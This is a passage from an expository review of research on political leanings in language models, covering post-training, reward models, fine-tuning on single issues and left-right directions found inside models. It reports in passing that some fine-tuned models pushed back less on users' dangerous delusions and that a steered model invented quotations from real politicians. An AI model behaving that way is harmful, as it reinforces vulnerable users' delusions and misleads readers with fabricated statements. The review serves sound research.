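Early evidence on left and right also pointed to post-training. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings had moved towards liberal opinion, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues with a similar result. Neuman and colleagues later gave 12 political scales to the base and tuned versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for six of the scales.

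| Scale | Range | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew ideology (low is liberal) | −10 to 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 8 to 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Sexism (low is more sexist) | 5 to 25 | 5 | 24 |
| Social dominance | 8 to 56 | 26 | 25 |
| General system justification | 8 to 72 | 39 | 34 |
| Economic system justification | 17 to 153 | 100 | 70 |

The tuned model was 11 per cent further left on average across all 12 scales. The sexism and authoritarianism scales account for the whole effect, as the other ten shifted about 1 per cent to the right on average.

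A tendency to agree with any statement could explain the base model's results on both of these scales. It strongly agreed with every sexism statement, and also with a statement that the country needs "a mighty leader" to destroy sinful new ways. On the Pew scale, a model must choose between two opposing statements on each of ten issues, including immigration and homosexuality, so it can't simply agree with everything. The base model picked the liberal statement all ten times, which a near-maximal authoritarian would be very unlikely to do.

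Yes-saying may not explain the base model's 68 on authoritarianism. A model that agreed with everything would score 40 on an evenly balanced scale, so yes-saying can produce a 68 only if nearly all eight statements favour authority. Yes-saying should also have raised the base model's score on general system justification, where most statements defend the existing order, but that score was close to the midpoint. Whatever caused the 68, the tuned model's 40 is exactly neutral, so tuning ended the agreement with authoritarian statements without producing the rejection that psychologists would expect on the left.

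Einwiller and colleagues got the opposite result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. On questions with fixed options, all three tuned versions gave authoritarian answers more often than the base model did. When the models answered freely, the rate was 25 per cent for the base model and 43, 34 and 31 per cent after successive stages of tuning, although the margins of error overlap widely. In realistic writing, the base model's rate was already low, and tuning lowered it further.

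Differences between the two tests could explain the disagreement. Many of the 15 scales in AuAu include statements on both sides, so agreeing with everything would move a base model's score towards the middle instead of the top. AuAu also counts mild and strong agreement alike, whereas much of the change in Llama is a drop from strong agreement to neutrality. Each result comes from only one model family, so there is no good evidence that post-training consistently makes models less authoritarian. Much of the fall from 68 to 40 is probably the loss of a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

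Neuman and colleagues also suggest that post-training might favour care and fairness because appeals to these values are the least likely to provoke complaints, while appeals to authority or purity look risky to a company. If so, selection for inoffensive answers would help to explain why models' answers to values tests mix kindness with caution. This explanation fits models' liberal answers on race and gender better than their answers on government spending, where neither side's view is especially offensive.

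### Rewards for truthful answers

In post-training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score possible answers, and then train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness and found that these models tended to lean left. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

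This may mean that left-leaning claims are more often true on the subjects those datasets cover. The datasets could also contain cues, such as topics or phrases, that are more common in both true statements and left-wing writing. Fulay and colleagues question whether the datasets represent truthfulness well.

Training on defensible claims can move a model right as well as left. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers, which for example stressed free markets and low public spending, moved the model to the right. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. Even a deliberately balanced set moved the model to the right.

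In a related experiment, Graham and colleagues trained one model on accurate food safety advice and another on the same advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, describing food as "pure" or "compromised". The second model became more credulous about health and science. It also did less to correct users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 for pushing back compared with 0.74 for the original GPT-4.1. Both sets of advice were accurate, so the model must have learned something from the tone, perhaps what kind of person writes that way. Rewarding a model for truth could similarly teach it to sound like the people who wrote the true statements, including on questions without a factual answer.

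### The developer's aims

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, compared 19 models from different countries by having each one describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, rather than state its opinions. The models wrote the descriptions in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was. The researchers labelled each figure with causes that the person supported or opposed, so they could work out which causes each model described more favourably.

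The models' ratings varied mainly along a line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation. Ratings varied with both the company's region and the language of the question. Western models, for example, gave higher ratings to supporters of equality and minority rights, and Russian models to supporters of traditional morality. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated progressive figures more favourably, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty.

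The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the creators' ideology and say they didn't try to identify causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, although most people wouldn't group the companies' politics that way.

Bladon and Bent's results show a similar problem. Post-training moved the model away from China for all three Western companies and towards it for three of the four Chinese ones, so six of the seven pairs moved in the direction they expected from the company's home. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China after post-training. The tuned model from Mistral, a French company, opposed France in English and favoured it in French, although in English it put only 9 per cent of its probability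 on the permitted answers.

The two studies also conflict on Qwen 2.5. Using Chinese-language descriptions of people, Buyl and colleagues found it more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was, and suggest that Alibaba wanted an international product. Bladon and Bent used forced choices in English and found that a smaller version favoured China over the United States at about 77 to 1. The choice of test can therefore change what a company appears to have aimed for.

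Developers that have stated an aim for their model's values have had mixed results. Buyl and colleagues note that the makers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values, and it was a progressive outlier in French and Spanish. Gab built Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments in the *Washington Post*'s test. National differences can also arise without anyone intending them. If people in Beijing write the example answers for one model and people in California write them for another, each group may write what seems reasonable to them.

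### Training on one issue

Several experiments have tested models for Converse's dynamic constraint by training them on a single issue. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left-wing or right-wing answers on one of six topics, after removing questions that touched on the other five. The models' answers on most other topics moved in the same direction as their answers on the trained one. Training on right-wing answers about race, for example, made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. As few as 100 examples were enough to shift a model's leaning across topics.

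GPT-4 wrote the training answers in that experiment, under instructions to imply a political side without naming it, and also graded the results. Graham and colleagues' academic answers on economics also moved GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice and the environment. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice on hiring and performance reviews, did the same, and moved the model about 90 per cent as far left as the left-wing economics answers did. The same pattern appeared when the model chose between two fixed answers and no judge was used. In Gemma 3, a smaller model, the shifts were between a fifth and a half as large.

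These models show constraint in Converse's sense, but the connections don't seem to result from reasoning from shared values. Training on a taste for country music also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Models trained on right-wing answers became more likely to choose turning right at a fork in the road and stirring clockwise. No view of justice or human nature connects lower taxes with turning right at a fork. The models seem to have learned which answers go together, partly from the words themselves, such as "right".

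Part of the effect may not be ideological. On prompts designed to draw out extreme views, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 for right-wing and 0.11 for left-wing extremism. After training on right-wing economics, it scored 0.28 and 0.31. A shift to the right alone should not have raised both scores about equally, so the training probably also weakened the model's resistance to leading questions.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports training one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' answers to nine political questions became more variable, but the two models answered similarly and neither moved clearly left or right. Narrow training can therefore change political answers without shifting them in a consistent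 direction. An experiment shows constraint only if two opposite sets of training data move the answers in opposite directions, as they did in the economics experiment.

### Left and right inside the model

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for ideology in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They asked three small models to write statements in the names of 552 American politicians and recorded the output of each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words. They then looked for weights that would turn a head's output into the politician's position, as measured by votes in Congress on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

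Suppose a head produces only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The predicted position is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.8, which is very conservative. Adding the weights to the head's numbers moves the model in the direction the weights define. The numbers become 2.5 and 0.8, and the prediction rises to 1.09.

The best heads' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the positions of politicians the researchers had left out when choosing the weights. Shuffling the positions at random reduced the correlation to about 0.15. The same weights predicted the slant of 400 news outlets when the models wrote in the outlets' names, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so the models had not just memorised facts about each politician. Adding the direction while the models wrote about nine issues made the text more conservative, and subtracting it made the text more liberal. The effect was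 most reliable on immigration and abortion and weaker on free speech and trust in science.

Positions on different issues therefore have a partly shared basis inside these models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four models on each of six topics and compared the activity of their neurons, the small units that make up much of a model. About 4 per cent of neurons differed between the two versions on every topic, and under 1 per cent differed only on particular topics. Copying the activity of the neurons that differed on every topic from a right-wing version into the original model moved its answers on all topics to the right. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the topic in question.

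But when the researchers froze the general neurons during training, the spread from one topic to others fell by only 20 per cent on average. Most of the spread must have happened through something other than those neurons. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the view that models represent different political dimensions separately, and looks for a direction for each one. A single left-right direction found from votes in Congress can't show whether models separate economic from social views, because American politicians' views on the two are usually both left-wing or both right-wing.

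It is also unclear whether these directions represent positions or party voices. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets. Given one tweet from each party, the direction ranks them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Pushing the model along it reversed some of the model's conclusions, such as whether Medicare for All would be good for patients. But when the model completed a sentence about repealing Obamacare, it opposed repeal whether it was pushed left or right. It attributed the criticism to a Democratic senator when pushed left and cited medical charities when pushed right. It often invented quotations from real politicians and commentators, as if it were playing a partisan.

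None of these experiments shows that positions and values are stored together. The closest evidence is from Graham and colleagues, whose training on economics also moved the model's answers in a category called moral reasoning. A judge model scored those answers only as left or right, so the scores don't show whether the trained model gave more weight to authority or less to care. Researchers could test this by pushing a model along the left-right direction while it advises an employee with an unreasonable boss. More deferential advice would connect the direction to values, but the model might only be portraying a conservative, including a conservative's values.

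Removing the direction would be a better test of the assistant's own answers. If its left-wing positions and its low deference to authority both faded, they would depend on something in common. Tam removed the party direction and got mixed results on policy alone. The model produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, a conservative attack on Medicare for All and a left-leaning warning about repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that the leaning may be spread through the whole model. If so, no single direction would contain the positions or the values behind them.
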